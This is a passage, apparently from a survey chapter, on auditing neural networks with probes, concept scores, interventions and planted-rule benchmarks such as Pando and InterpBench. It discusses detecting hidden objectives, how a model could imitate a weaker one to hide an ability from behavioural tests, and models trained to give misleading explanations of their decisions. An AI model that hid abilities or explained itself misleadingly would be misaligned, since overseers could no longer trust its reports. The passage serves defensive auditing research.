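Concepts in real data are often correlated, which can produce a false detection even when researchers train the probe with correct labels. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) measured this effect in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* by varying the strength of the correlation. In one experiment, a model had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "no" or "never". They define κ as the share of examples in which the two labels agree, with contradiction and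 negation either both present or both absent. At κ = 0.5 neither label helps predict the other, and at κ = 1 they always agree.

The researchers trained a model only on examples without negation words, so that it could not learn to rely on them. They then trained a probe to detect negation in the model's activations. The probe's accuracy was about 50% at κ = 0.5, as expected if the activations don't encode negation, but it rose as κ increased. The same thing happened with artificial sentences, where the task was to detect number words and the concept was sentence length. When the activations contained the concept, accuracy started at about 94.5% and still rose with κ.

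A simple count explains the rise. Suppose the activations show perfectly whether there is a contradiction but carry no other information about negation. The probe can then do no better than to answer "negation" whenever there is a contradiction. For 100 examples:

| κ | Both present | Contradiction only | Negation only | Neither | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
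| 0.7 | 35 | 15 | 15 | 35 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% |

An auditor who saw only the 90% accuracy might conclude that the model encodes negation. The error shows up in the ten examples where the two labels disagree, because the probe gets all of them wrong. Kumar and colleagues measure this problem with a "spuriousness score", which compares a probe's accuracy on such examples with that of a probe trained without the correlation.

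Their main theoretical result is more surprising. A probe may rely on a correlated feature even when the activations contain the target concept and the concept alone is enough for perfect accuracy. Many linear classifiers tend towards the solution with the largest margin, which is the distance between the decision boundary and the closest example. Take four examples, each with one concept feature and one task feature:

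| Example | Concept label | Concept feature | Task feature | Margin using concept only | Margin using both equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| B | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| C | +1 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| D | −1 | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

Both probes classify all four examples correctly. But the smallest margin is 1 for the probe that uses only the concept feature and 1.41 for the mixed probe, which uses both features, so training favors the mixed probe. This happens because the task feature agrees with the concept label on A and B, the examples closest to the boundary. Balancing the labels would not have prevented the problem, because the task feature already agrees with the concept label only half the time. On a new example with a concept feature of 1 and a task feature of −2, the mixed probe gives the wrong answer.

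This also affects amnesic probing, a method for testing whether a model uses a concept. Researchers train a probe for the concept, remove the probe's direction from the activations, and usually repeat this several times. If the model then does worse at its task, they conclude that it was using the concept. But in the example above, removing the mixed probe's direction damages the task feature, leaving A and B with identical activations although their task features were opposite.

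Kumar and colleagues applied the deletion to models trained not to use the concept, where it should have made no difference. Task accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every value of κ in the artificial sentences, and it fell to chance at every value except 0.5 in the contradiction task. Stopping early can leave the model more sensitive to sentence length than it was before the deletion. At κ = 0.8 in the artificial sentences, changing a sentence's length moved the model's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points at the point where accuracy began to drop. An intervention is therefore unreliable when the probe that decides what to change is inaccurate.

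### ICON: scoring correlated concepts together

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) addresses correlation by analysing all the labelled concepts at once. The method measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept accounts for, given the other concepts and the outcome the model predicts.

ICON first uses partial least squares, a statistical technique that finds a weighted combination of concepts and a weighted combination of activations that vary together as strongly as possible. It removes these combinations from the data and repeats the search on what is left. ICON then divides the variation in each combination of activations among the original concepts. The concept with the largest weight is credited with everything it can explain, and each later concept only with what it adds. Suppose a combination of activations exactly follows concept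 A, and concept B has a correlation of 0.8 with A. B would appear to explain 64% of the variation (0.8²) if tested alone, but ICON considers A first and credits it with 100%, which leaves nothing for B. ICON also reports the share of a layer's variation that no concept explains.

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on simulated images for which they had defined 100 concepts. Only 15 affected the images, so the correct importance of the other 85 was zero. Across 90 trained networks, they measured error on a scale from 0 (perfect agreement with the known importances) to 1. In the two layers before the output, ICON's average error was 0.34 and 0.22, while the best of seven other methods had 0.52 and 0.39. At the output, a standard regression measure did slightly better than ICON (0.14 against 0.15). When the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance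 that linear probes assigned to the irrelevant ones grew by a factor of 8 to 12, compared with at most 1.2 for ICON.

The second test used ten skin-image classifiers. The researchers pasted a microscope lens into some of the melanoma images in the training data, and the share of melanomas with the lens ranged from 0% to 90% across the models. ICON's score for the lens at the output rose from about 0% to 43% of the total for all concepts. The accuracy that models gained from the lens also rose, but only to 7 percentage points.

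To look for false detections, they audited the model trained without the lens, using test images in which the correlation between lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON's score for the lens in the last two layers was below 1% at every correlation, while the linear probe's score rose with the correlation and reached 12%. ICON also scored below 1% for a timestamp that was absent from every model's training images, even when the timestamp correlated at 0.95 with a lens that the model did use.

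These are good results, but they partly assume that the correct answer is zero. A model trained without images of a lens cannot have learned to use one as a sign of melanoma, but a lens might still affect its predictions, for example because the dark border resembles something it did learn. Changing only the lens in each image and measuring how the predictions change would test this.

On brain scans, where nobody knew the right answer, ICON suggested that a model for detecting binge drinking relied mainly on the person's sex. Another model, trained on data in which sex and binge drinking were unrelated, was 53.3% accurate, close to chance, compared with 60.0% for the first model. This supports ICON's result.

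ICON's rule for dividing shared variation reduces false alarms, but it can also make ICON miss a concept the model uses. When two concepts overlap, the data cannot show which one accounts for the variation they share, and ICON assigns it to the one with the larger weight, even if the model actually uses the other. ICON can also miss concepts that the activations encode nonlinearly, and it cannot identify a concept that nobody has labelled. In a model that predicts age from brain scans, about 22% of the variation in the output remained unexplained, which could be due to nonlinear encoding or unlabelled concepts.

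### How much one distractor can show

The "Banana" and "Shed" results refute the claim that CCS finds only knowledge, but they don't show how often CCS goes wrong on ordinary data. Farquhar and colleagues consider such a drastic feature unlikely in a real dataset, so they then tested opinions and ordinary changes of wording.

A tool that passes a distractor test may still fail on a slightly different distractor. In T5-FLAN-XXL, a single mention of Alice's opinion was too weak to clearly mislead the methods. When the prompt repeated the opinion several times, the methods usually found the opinion instead of the correct answer.

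Testing a tool with more distractors puts a tighter limit on its failure rate, provided testers choose them at random from a defined set. If the tool passes one such test, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate for that set is still 95%. If it passes 20 out of 20, the limit is about 14%. The limit doesn't apply to other kinds of distractors, such as opinions when the set contained random words, or correlated features when it contained uncorrelated ones.

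The most useful distractors closely resemble the target. To test a tool meant to find a model's own hidden objective, testers could use a story about a character who has that objective. The model may have to represent the character's objective to continue the story well, even if that objective doesn't influence what the model does elsewhere.

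## What a claim that a model lacks a concept can rest on

An audit of a loan model may report that no probe could read the planted rule even though the model follows it. The probe may be too simple, or the auditor may have looked at the wrong layer. The test applications may include hardly any renters from the last week of the month, or the software may have loaded the model incorrectly. Concluding that the model lacks the rule therefore takes more evidence than one run of one tool that found nothing.

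A model lacks a concept, relative to a stated class of readers and interventions, if no reader in the class shows that the model encodes the concept and no intervention shows that the model uses it. A claim of absence therefore requires every reader in the class to fail, and a single success refutes it. The class has to be stated because, with no limit on the reader, almost no model would lack any concept.

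### Equal readings from different states

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes any observer by its partition, the way it sorts inputs into groups whose members it cannot tell apart. The observer must reach the same conclusion about every input in a group. When the observer is a probe, it reads the model's internal state for each input. Different readings for two inputs show that the states differ, but equal readings don't show whether the states are the same.

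Take two loan applications from renters that are identical except that one arrived on the 10th of the month and the other on the 28th. Two models each represent an application with two numbers:

| | State for the 10th | State for the 28th | Readings of the first number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (0.6, 0) | (0.6, 1) | 0.6 and 0.6 |
| Model B | (0.6, 0) | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 and 0.6 |

A probe that reads only the first number gives the same result for both models, even though only model A distinguishes the dates. A probe that returns both numbers would tell the models apart.

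To certify that a concept is absent, Mahran requires a probe that never gives the same reading to two different states the model can produce. Equal readings then prove equal states, but only in the layer the probe reads. In model B, the date could still reach the decision through a connection that bypasses that layer.

Ordinary probes don't meet this condition. A linear probe for a yes/no concept reduces hundreds or thousands of activations to one score, and better training doesn't change that. A second probe helps only if it distinguishes at least two states that the first one scores the same, so negative results from ten nearly identical probes provide little more evidence than a negative result from one.

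The condition is stricter than many audits need. An auditor can still claim that no linear probe trained on 10,000 applications could read the rule, and others can test that claim. The argument also treats states as either equal or different, though Mahran acknowledges that real discrimination is noisy and graded. Two states may differ only in the eighth decimal place, and the later layers may never respond to the difference.

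Mahran concludes that a model able to draw every distinction a weaker model draws could reproduce the weaker model's answers exactly, in which case no test that observes only outputs would tell them apart. Anyone who claims from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability is therefore assuming that the model isn't hiding it. The result shows that such imitation is possible, but not that any real model would do it or could work out how.

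### Checking that the tool would have noticed

A positive control is a known case that auditors run through the same tool on the same model to show that the tool can detect something that is there. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *The Mask Is Not the Model* that they needed one even though their test compared complete activations.

They were checking that the activations at each position don't depend on later tokens, a basic requirement of language models that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the activations do depend on later tokens, the model has access to text it is supposed to predict, and its test scores may be too high. The researchers gave each model two sequences that differed only in the last token, and compared the activations at all earlier positions in every layer. In a correct model, the largest difference is exactly zero. Apart from rounding,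 this comparison loses no information, so it meets Mahran's condition for the two sequences tested.

As a positive control, they injected eight kinds of leak at three depths, for 24 faults per model. In eight public models, the test detected all 192 faults and identified the correct layer each time. Three models from the Falcon-H1 family also showed a difference of zero in every layer, but the test detected none of the 24 faults in each. As loaded on the researchers' system, these three models gave the same output whatever the input, so no leak could have shown up.

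Kim and colleagues therefore accept a clean verdict only if the positive control succeeds on the same loaded copy of the model, and they listed these three models as "not audited". Without the control, they would have reported three unsupported clean verdicts. They make no claim about whether these models leak. They later tested a Falcon-H1 model that did respond to its input and found no leak, but they call that verdict provisional because they couldn't inject faults into the model.

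A successful control doesn't show that the tests would catch faults their inputs never trigger. The first tests used sequences of 48 tokens. Two other models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, process text in chunks of 256 and 128 tokens. In both, a programming error let later tokens affect earlier ones once the text was longer than one chunk. At 48 tokens, both models would have passed, and the control would probably have succeeded too, because the injected faults don't depend on chunk length. The researchers found the error only after questioning their choice of 48 tokens. For the loan model, the equivalent mistake would be to test only with applications from the first half of the month.

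The strength of the control also matters. The 24 faults were strong. When the researchers weakened one kind of leak in a single model, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounded it away completely at about a hundred-billionth of its original strength. Few auditors will care about leaks that small, but they can use the same approach with planted functions, planting weaker and weaker versions and reporting the weakest one that the tool still finds.

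### Removing a concept to see whether the model needs it

Some claims that a model lacks a concept are claims that it doesn't use the concept. Auditors often test this by deleting only the first direction that a probe finds for the concept, although amnesic probing usually deletes several. If accuracy hardly changes, they conclude that the model didn't need the concept. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this conclusion doesn't follow, because the deletion may leave the concept in place.

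Suppose a layer stores a concept y twice, so that its state is (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Setting that number to zero leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. If the later layers use only the second number, the model's accuracy doesn't change, although the model still depends on y. If they use only the first, accuracy collapses, although the layer still contains y. The auditor can't infer from either result how accurate the model would be without y.

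Jiang tested this on small four-layer models. In the parity task, the model reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports after each digit whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Other tasks were to track a sequence of permutations and to report how deeply brackets are nested. In each task, the concept Jiang probed was the answer the model had to give, so the models clearly needed it.

Deleting one direction reduced accuracy on parity and permutations by at most 4.9%, but newly trained probes could still detect the concept afterward. An auditor who saw only the small drop in accuracy might conclude that the concept was unnecessary. For Mamba, an architecture that updates a running state as it processes input, probe accuracy on parity was 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 after it. Across all the tasks, probe accuracy changed by no more than 0.02 in 58 of 60 trained models.

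Jiang then kept deleting directions until no linear probe did better than chance, or until 100 directions were gone, and compared the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. In nine of the ten combinations of architecture and task for parity and permutations, the models lost between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance. Random deletions cost at most 3.9%. Single deletions had therefore given the wrong answer. (The bracket results are harder to read at this point, since 100 directions are most of a layer with 128 dimensions, and deleting random ones cost between 31% and 64%.)

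The exception was Mamba on parity, where the loss averaged 46% and varied widely. In one of the four models trained for this combination, deleting 23 directions from the last layer left a new probe with 51.4% accuracy, close to the 50% expected by chance, yet the model still solved the task. The model had to produce its answer from what remained in that layer, so parity presumably survived in a form that linear probes couldn't detect. The probe's low accuracy is therefore not good evidence that the model could do without parity. Jiang acknowledges that the method removes only what a linear probe can find.

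If deleting a concept seems to have no effect, the auditor can check the deletion by retraining the probe, which takes little compute. If the new probe recovers the concept, the test hasn't shown whether the model needs it. Removing a concept completely can also be hard in larger models. Jiang repeated the test on language models with 130 and 160 million parameters, and the probe fell to chance before the limit of 256 directions in only 4 of 16 cases.

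### Image models that are supposed to have lost a concept

Developers use concept erasure to remove a concept, such as nudity or a copyrighted character, from a text-to-image model. They usually judge the result by the images the model produces, but a model that no longer draws cats when asked may still be able to draw them.

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) audited six erasure methods on thirteen concepts, including cats, Van Gogh's style and Pikachu. For each of the 78 combinations they prepared 200 candidate units, each a prompt paired with a random starting point for the image, or 15,600 in all. For about a fifth of these, an automatic image detector found the concept in the images from both the original model and the edited one. In those cases an ordinary prompt was enough to refute the claim of erasure, and there was no need to examine the activations.

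The researchers then examined the cases where the concept had disappeared from the images. Eleven combinations had too few such cases, leaving 67. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, with only a few active at once. They compared prompts that differed only in the concept, such as "cat" and "dog", to find features whose response to the concept had weakened after the edit. They then added the original model's values for these features to the edited model's activations, leaving the prompt and weights unchanged. A combination counted as recovered if the detector found the concept at least 20 percentage points more often than with random features and if the difference in scores was statistically significant.

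| Type of concept | Combinations tested | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and nudity | 28 | 26 |
| Styles and copyrighted material | 39 | 14 |
| Total | 67 | 40 |

The internal audit found that many models that no longer drew a concept did so again after a fixed push. These figures are exploratory because they count a combination as recovered if either of two versions of the method worked, and because the researchers had already looked at some test results while developing the method. In a fresh test on one cat-erased model, the detector found cats in 7 of 48 images, compared with 0 of 48 for random features, a difference below the 20-point margin. The detector can also respond to cat fur in an image with no cat.

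A recovery is also hard to interpret as evidence about the edited model, because the added values come from the original model and carry information about the concept. They can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Shi and colleagues therefore say that the edited model responds to the supplied direction, and leave open how much of the concept it had kept.

Failures to recover a concept are also hard to interpret. The sparse features recovered almost nothing for the styles of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, but a simpler intervention, adding the average difference between activations with and without the concept, brought back their brushwork. An auditor who had tried only the sparse features might have concluded that the model no longer had these styles.

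### What a negative verdict is worth in the loan example

Even when an auditor cannot prove that a model lacks a function, a negative result can make its absence more likely. How much more likely depends on how often the tool misses functions that are present.

The loan tool caught 45 of 50 planted models, so its sensitivity has an exact binomial 95% interval of about 78% to 97%. This calculation treats the 50 models as independent random draws from the population the auditor cares about. If all 50 had the same base model, rule and data, and differed only in their random starting weights, the interval would apply to retraining on that rule but would not apply to other rules.

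A perfect score leaves room for misses too. If the tool's true miss rate is m, its chance of catching all 50 models is (1 − m)⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when m is about 5.8%, so 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a miss rate of up to 5.8%. (This is a one-sided 95% limit. The upper end of a two-sided interval is 7.1%.)

The limit on a tool's miss rate is less reassuring when many of the test models share a behaviour. The 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues built cover only 14 behaviours. If a tool caught all 56, the same calculation would give a limit of 5.2%. But if the tool always catches either every model with a given behaviour or none of them, the perfect score amounts to only 14 successes. The limit for new behaviours then rises to about 19%, even if those 14 are a random sample of the behaviours that matter.

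Now suppose that 10% of the models an auditor examines have a natural hidden objective, and that the tool wrongly flags 10% of the others. Among 1,000 models, 100 have an objective and 900 don't. The result depends heavily on the tool's sensitivity to natural objectives:

| | Sensitivity 0.9 | Sensitivity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Have an objective, not flagged | 10 | 70 |
| Have no objective, not flagged | 810 | 810 |
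| Share of unflagged models that have one | 1.2% | 8.0% |

With a sensitivity of 0.9, a negative verdict reduces the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to 1.2%. With a sensitivity of 0.3, the probability falls only to 8%. At 0.1, the tool would flag models with and without a hidden objective equally often, so the probability would stay at 10%.

The 1.2% figure holds only if natural objectives are as easy for the tool to find as the 50 planted rules were. The 8% figure is for objectives that are much harder to find, and its detection rate of 0.3 is illustrative rather than measured. Both figures also depend on the audited model coming from a population in which one model in ten has an objective, a share nobody has measured. The false-alarm rate matters much less. Raising it to 21%, roughly the top of its 95% interval in the loan test, would only increase the 1.2% to 1.4%.

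Testing more models with the same loan rule would narrow the interval around 0.9, but it wouldn't show whether 0.9 or 0.3 is the right figure for natural objectives. Running the same tool on the audited model again wouldn't show this either if the tool misses the same objective every time.

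## Planted decision rules with exactly known answers

A tool's sensitivity depends partly on the rule it has to find. The planted loan rule uses two inputs and covers 8% of applicants, so a tool that finds it could still miss a rule that uses five inputs or covers 1%. When the planted function is an explicit rule over named inputs, researchers can vary the number of inputs and the share of cases covered, and measure how the tool's performance changes.

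### What researchers can vary

The simplest property is the number of inputs the rule uses. If a model has ten inputs, the rule could use any of 10 single inputs, 45 pairs or 210 sets of four.

Rules also differ in depth. In a decision tree, the result of each test determines the next one, and the tree's depth is the number of tests on the way to an answer. A complete tree of depth d, with two branches at every test, has 2^d − 1 tests and 2^d end points. A tree of depth 4 has 15 tests and 16 end points, so ten labelled examples can't cover every end point. If inputs reach every end point equally often, ten random examples cover about 7.6 of the 16 on average.

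Class balance is the share of inputs that receive each answer. It matters because an auditor learns little about a rare case from random examples. The loan rule applies to 8% of applicants, so the chance that it applies to none of ten random applicants is 0.92¹⁰, or about 43%.

Researchers can also vary how much a rule depends on concepts that the auditor knows about. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, use simulated data with five known concepts and between 2 and 15 unobserved ones. The label is 1 if this sum is positive:

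(1 − ω) × (weighted sum of known concepts) + ω × (weighted sum of unobserved concepts) + noise

They set ω between 0.1 and 0.9. A larger ω gives the unobserved concepts more weight, but their share of the total also depends on how many there are. If the concepts are independent and all the weights come from the same distribution, then at ω = 0.5 five unobserved concepts account on average for half of the variation that isn't noise, and fifteen account for three quarters.

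Verghese and colleagues used this data to study models that predict named concepts and then use them to give an answer, with a separate channel for whatever the concepts miss. A person can correct a concept the model got wrong, but these corrections tended to damage the final answers more as ω increased.

A small case based on one of their proofs shows how this can happen. The right answer is C + 2U, where C is a known concept and U an unobserved one, each either 0 or 1. The model predicts C, stores the XOR of that prediction with U in its other channel, and recovers U by applying XOR again. Suppose C = 1 and U = 0, but the model predicts C = 0. The channel holds 0, so the model recovers U = 0 and answers 0 when the right answer is 1. If someone corrects the predicted C to 1, the model recovers U as 1 XOR 0 = 1 and answers 3. The error grows from 1 to 2 even though the correction was accurate.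 An auditor who tried to measure the model's use of C this way would also change the value of U that the model recovers.

### A hidden tree in each model

*Pando* uses 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, each with its own random decision tree. Each model works in one of three scenarios, deciding whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a safety policy. Five of the ten input fields are numeric, and the other five have two possible values. The researchers trained 20 models for each combination of three scenarios, four tree depths and three kinds of explanation. They kept only models that scored above 95% on held-out inputs and retrained the others.

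A tree of depth d uses exactly d fields and tests all of them on every path. Depth and the number of inputs therefore rise together, so the benchmark can't separate their effects. The researchers kept the balance of answers between 40/60 and 60/40.

In one example from the policy scenario, an unauthorised user with a trust score of 22 makes a request that scores 85 for complexity and 90 for estimated risk. Oversight is low and logging is off. The path for this input uses only three of these fields. It requires low oversight, no logging and an estimated risk above 70, and it ends in "yes".

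What the model learned to write after its answer depends on the condition:

- With faithful explanations, it gives the true reasons, which are low oversight, no logging and a risk above 70.
- With no explanations, it learned only to answer yes or no.
- With misleading explanations, it gives reasons from a second tree that uses different fields. Here it would cite the unauthorised user, a complexity above 80 and a trust score below 50.

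All three misleading reasons are true of this input, so this case alone can't show that they are misleading. But the planted rule would give the same answer if the user were authorised.

The auditor is another language model, GPT-5.1. It receives ten random inputs with the model's answers and, in most runs, the output of one tool for those inputs. It writes the rule it infers, and GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 other inputs. The score is the percentage of the model's answers that this procedure predicts correctly.

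### When asking the model would have been enough

*Pando* uses the term "elicitation confounder" for the problem of crediting a tool with finding a rule that the model would have revealed anyway. It also gives an upper limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the labelled examples, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Acc* is the best accuracy that any auditor could reach with the information in brackets:

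Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I(Y; W | D, V, X) is the information that the tool's output adds about the answer for someone who already has the examples, the explanation and the new input.

The proof starts from an ideal auditor, who always predicts the more likely answer. If the probability of "yes" is η, this auditor is right with probability ½ + |η − ½|. Seeing the tool's output changes η to η′, so average accuracy can rise by no more than the average of |η′ − η|. Pinsker's inequality limits each change to √(KL/2), where KL measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. The average of KL equals the information term. The bound follows because an average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average.

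For a gain of 5 percentage points, the bound requires 0.05 ≤ √(I/2), so the tool must supply information I of at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). This is less than 1% of the 0.69-nat maximum for a yes/no answer. If the explanation already determines the answer, I is zero and no tool can help.

The bound doesn't guarantee that extra information improves accuracy. Suppose the auditor gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, and the tool's output changes this to 0.8 or 1.0, each half the time. The output carries about 0.075 nats of information, so the bound allows a gain of up to 19 points. But "yes" is the best prediction in both cases, so the actual gain is zero.

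### What each tool added

The gradient method measures how strongly the model's preference for "yes" over "no" responds to small changes in each field's representation. Relevance patching (RelP) is a variant that changes how the calculation passes back through the network. The logit lens shows which words each layer would produce if it were the last. Another tool lists sparse-autoencoder features with a short description of each. The circuit tracer draws a graph of how such features lead to the answer. To get the model's own explanation, the researchers wrote "yes, because" or "no, because" and let the model continue.

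| What the auditor received besides the ten examples | No explanations (%) | Faithful (%) | Misleading (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracer | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

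RelP added between 3.7 and 6.4 points, and gradients added between 2.6 and 2.9. The other tools added almost nothing, and the circuit tracer lowered the score by 2.3 points when explanations were faithful. A tool can lower the score because extra information can distract a real auditor, even though it can't hurt an ideal one. The 90% intervals extend about 2 points on either side, so the gain from gradients is less certain than the gain from RelP.

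Faithful explanations beat every tool, but the auditors who received a tool's output did not also receive the explanation, so the table doesn't show what a tool would add to a faithful explanation. The 81.8% figure may also understate how much asking could reveal, because the researchers cut each explanation off after ten tokens and each one describes only a single path through the tree.

The task was harder at greater depth for every method. Without explanations, accuracy with RelP fell from 96.6% at depth 1 to 60.8% at depth 4, and accuracy with the examples alone fell from 94.4% to 57.2%. RelP's lead was largest at depths 2 and 3, at about 6.5 points. The lead also grew when the auditor had fewer examples, and reached about 10 points with three examples.

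These scores understate how well RelP identifies the right fields. The researchers also used F1 to compare the fields in the auditor's rule with those in the tree. F1 falls when the auditor names a wrong field or misses a right one. At depth 4, F1 was 56.7% with RelP and 34.0% with the examples alone, although prediction accuracy differed by only 3.6 points. An auditor that knows the four fields must still work out the tree's 15 tests.

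An auditor can fail to use information that a tool provides, as happened with one depth-3 model. The model's rule used a car's colour, horsepower and drivetrain, and these three fields had the highest average scores. GPT-5.1, which had been told to start with a simple rule, wrote that the model answers yes for white cars with front-wheel drive. This proposed rule left out horsepower and predicted 75% of the model's answers.

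### Why gradients helped and other tools did not

To explain the results, the researchers examined the scores each tool gave to the five two-valued fields in 80 of the car models. They measured how much of the variation in these scores is explained by which field is scored, how much more is explained by also knowing the field's value, and how much more by then knowing whether the rule uses the field.

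| Tool | Which field it is (%) | Its value (%) | Whether the rule uses it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4 | 1.9 | 55.5 |
| Gradient | 5.3 | 2.0 | 19.0 |
| Logit lens | 46.8 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features, most distinctive | 32.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features, ranked by gradient | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Only the last column helps an auditor find the rule. The logit lens scores some fields high and others low in every car model, whatever the rule. The most distinctive sparse-autoencoder features have a similar problem. Their descriptions mention a car's condition about 123 times per input when the rule uses condition and about 110 times when it doesn't, so an auditor reading them would suspect condition in almost any model. The descriptions never mention colour.

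These descriptions may show that a model encodes the car's condition, but not that the model uses that information. A gradient measures how the output responds to a change, which is much closer to the definition of use.

The researchers also tested whether a field's score can be used to tell if the rule uses that field. They took one score from a model that uses the field and one from a model that doesn't, and measured how often the first was higher, with 0.5 being chance. Averaged over all ten fields, the result was 0.90 for RelP, 0.85 for gradients and about 0.50 for every version of the sparse-autoencoder scores. The sparse-autoencoder scores therefore gave the auditor almost no information about which fields the rule uses, at least when they come from matching feature descriptions to field names. Another way of reading the same features might work better, but an automated search through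 78 versions of the auditor, over about 25 hours, didn't find one. Its best version beat RelP by only 1 to 2 points.

### Planted signals in real images

The auditor in these tests knows the ten fields that the rule might use, but someone auditing an image model usually has no such list. Adebayo and colleagues planted three signals in real images: a hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background. The images were hand X-rays for estimating bone age, knee X-rays for grading arthritis, and photographs of dogs.

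They first tested heat maps, which show how much each pixel matters to a prediction. Since the researchers knew where the tag was, they could compare each heat map with an ideal one that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For plain gradients on tagged images, the average similarity was:

| Images | Model that relies on the tag | Model that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
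| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Heat maps highlight the tag almost as much in models that ignore it (second column) as in models that rely on it (first column), and for the dogs they highlight it slightly more in the models that ignore it. The first column alone therefore doesn't show that heat maps detect the planted signal. They may highlight the tag whether or not the model uses it, because it is a sharp, high-contrast object. None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background.

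TCAV, a different method, did better on false alarms. The user supplies example images of a concept, such as images with hospital tags, and TCAV estimates how much moving the activations towards that concept raises the score for a class. It detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and the comparison with clean models showed no sign of a false alarm. However, TCAV tests only the concepts the user supplies. When the researchers left out the tag and tested only ordinary medical concepts, the results for planted and clean models did not differ significantly.

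They then asked 200 people to judge whether a dog-breed model was ready for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. One group knew about the possible planted signals and the other did not. The median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | Clean model, not told | Planted model, not told | Clean model, told | Planted model, told |
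|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only the people who knew about the signals and used TCAV rejected the planted model. But knowing what to look for may have made people stricter without making them better at telling the models apart. With TCAV, the planted model scored one point below the clean model whether or not people had been told about the signals, and telling them lowered both ratings by a point. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle which explanation is right.

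*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, published the same year, replaced the human judge with a trained classifier. For each signal, the paper trained 100 planted and 100 clean models on images of simple shapes. It then trained a classifier on explanations from 140 of these models and tested whether it could tell planted models from clean ones using explanations from the other 60. When the signal was a small square, the classifier was right 79.9% of the time with heat maps, 88.7% with influential training images and 71.5% with extracted concepts, compared with 50% for guessing. With heat maps, it was right 83.7% of the time even on images that lacked the square but belonged to the class the square had marked.

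The explanations therefore contain evidence of a signal even when the signal isn't in the image. However, the classifier had learned from 70 models labelled as having the same planted signal. An auditor looking for an unknown signal has no such examples, and making them would require knowing the signal well enough to plant it.

The reply also found a weakness in the similarity measures. For untagged images, Adebayo and colleagues compare the explanations of a planted model with those of a clean model, and treat high similarity as a sign that an auditor would notice nothing. In a simulated test of this measure, ideal heat maps scored 0.991 and random noise scored 0.996. The classifier separated the two cases easily, with 82.3% accuracy for the ideal heat maps and 51.2% for the noise.

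### The same function with a different mechanism

Researchers who plant a rule know which answer a model should give, but not how the model computes it. A loan model could check whether the applicant rents before or after checking the date, and make the same decisions either way. *Pando* can therefore grade a tool that names the relevant fields, but not one that claims a particular layer compares the risk score with 70. *Pando* does not claim that its models store the rule as a tree.

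Tests of the second kind of claim need models whose internal steps researchers know. The program Tracr can compile simple algorithms directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. But most of the resulting weights are zero, so these networks look very different from trained ones. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained 86 small transformers to follow a chosen circuit, a set of components that each do a specified part of the computation.

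The researchers run the network on one input, but replace the activations of one component with those from a second input. They make the same swap in the intended circuit and train the network to match the circuit's output. An older version of this method made swaps only in components that belong to the circuit, so it didn't directly constrain how the other components affect the output.

Suppose the intended function is 3x + 2, and one component is supposed to compute it. The network could also contain two other components that add x and −x to the output. Their contributions cancel, so every answer is right, and swapping in the intended component's value from another input gives the expected result. But if x is 1 and only the component that adds x is given its value for x = 4, the output changes from 5 to 8, even though that component shouldn't affect the output according to the intended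 circuit.

With the older method, some components outside the circuit still had large effects. Gupta and colleagues fixed this by also making swaps in those outside components and penalising any change in the output. They trained the main models until both kinds of swap always gave the right result on held-out data. The new guarantee covers only inputs like those used in training, and a component outside the circuit may still contribute a constant amount.

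They then tested five automatic circuit-finding methods on 16 of the models. One called ACDC, which removes connections that have little effect on the output, clearly outperformed a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons, which used circuits that people had worked out by hand, had left unclear which of the two was better. Each model performs only one small task, and the researchers know its mechanism because they imposed it. Ordinary training might have produced a different circuit for the same task.

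### How the choice of rule can favour a tool

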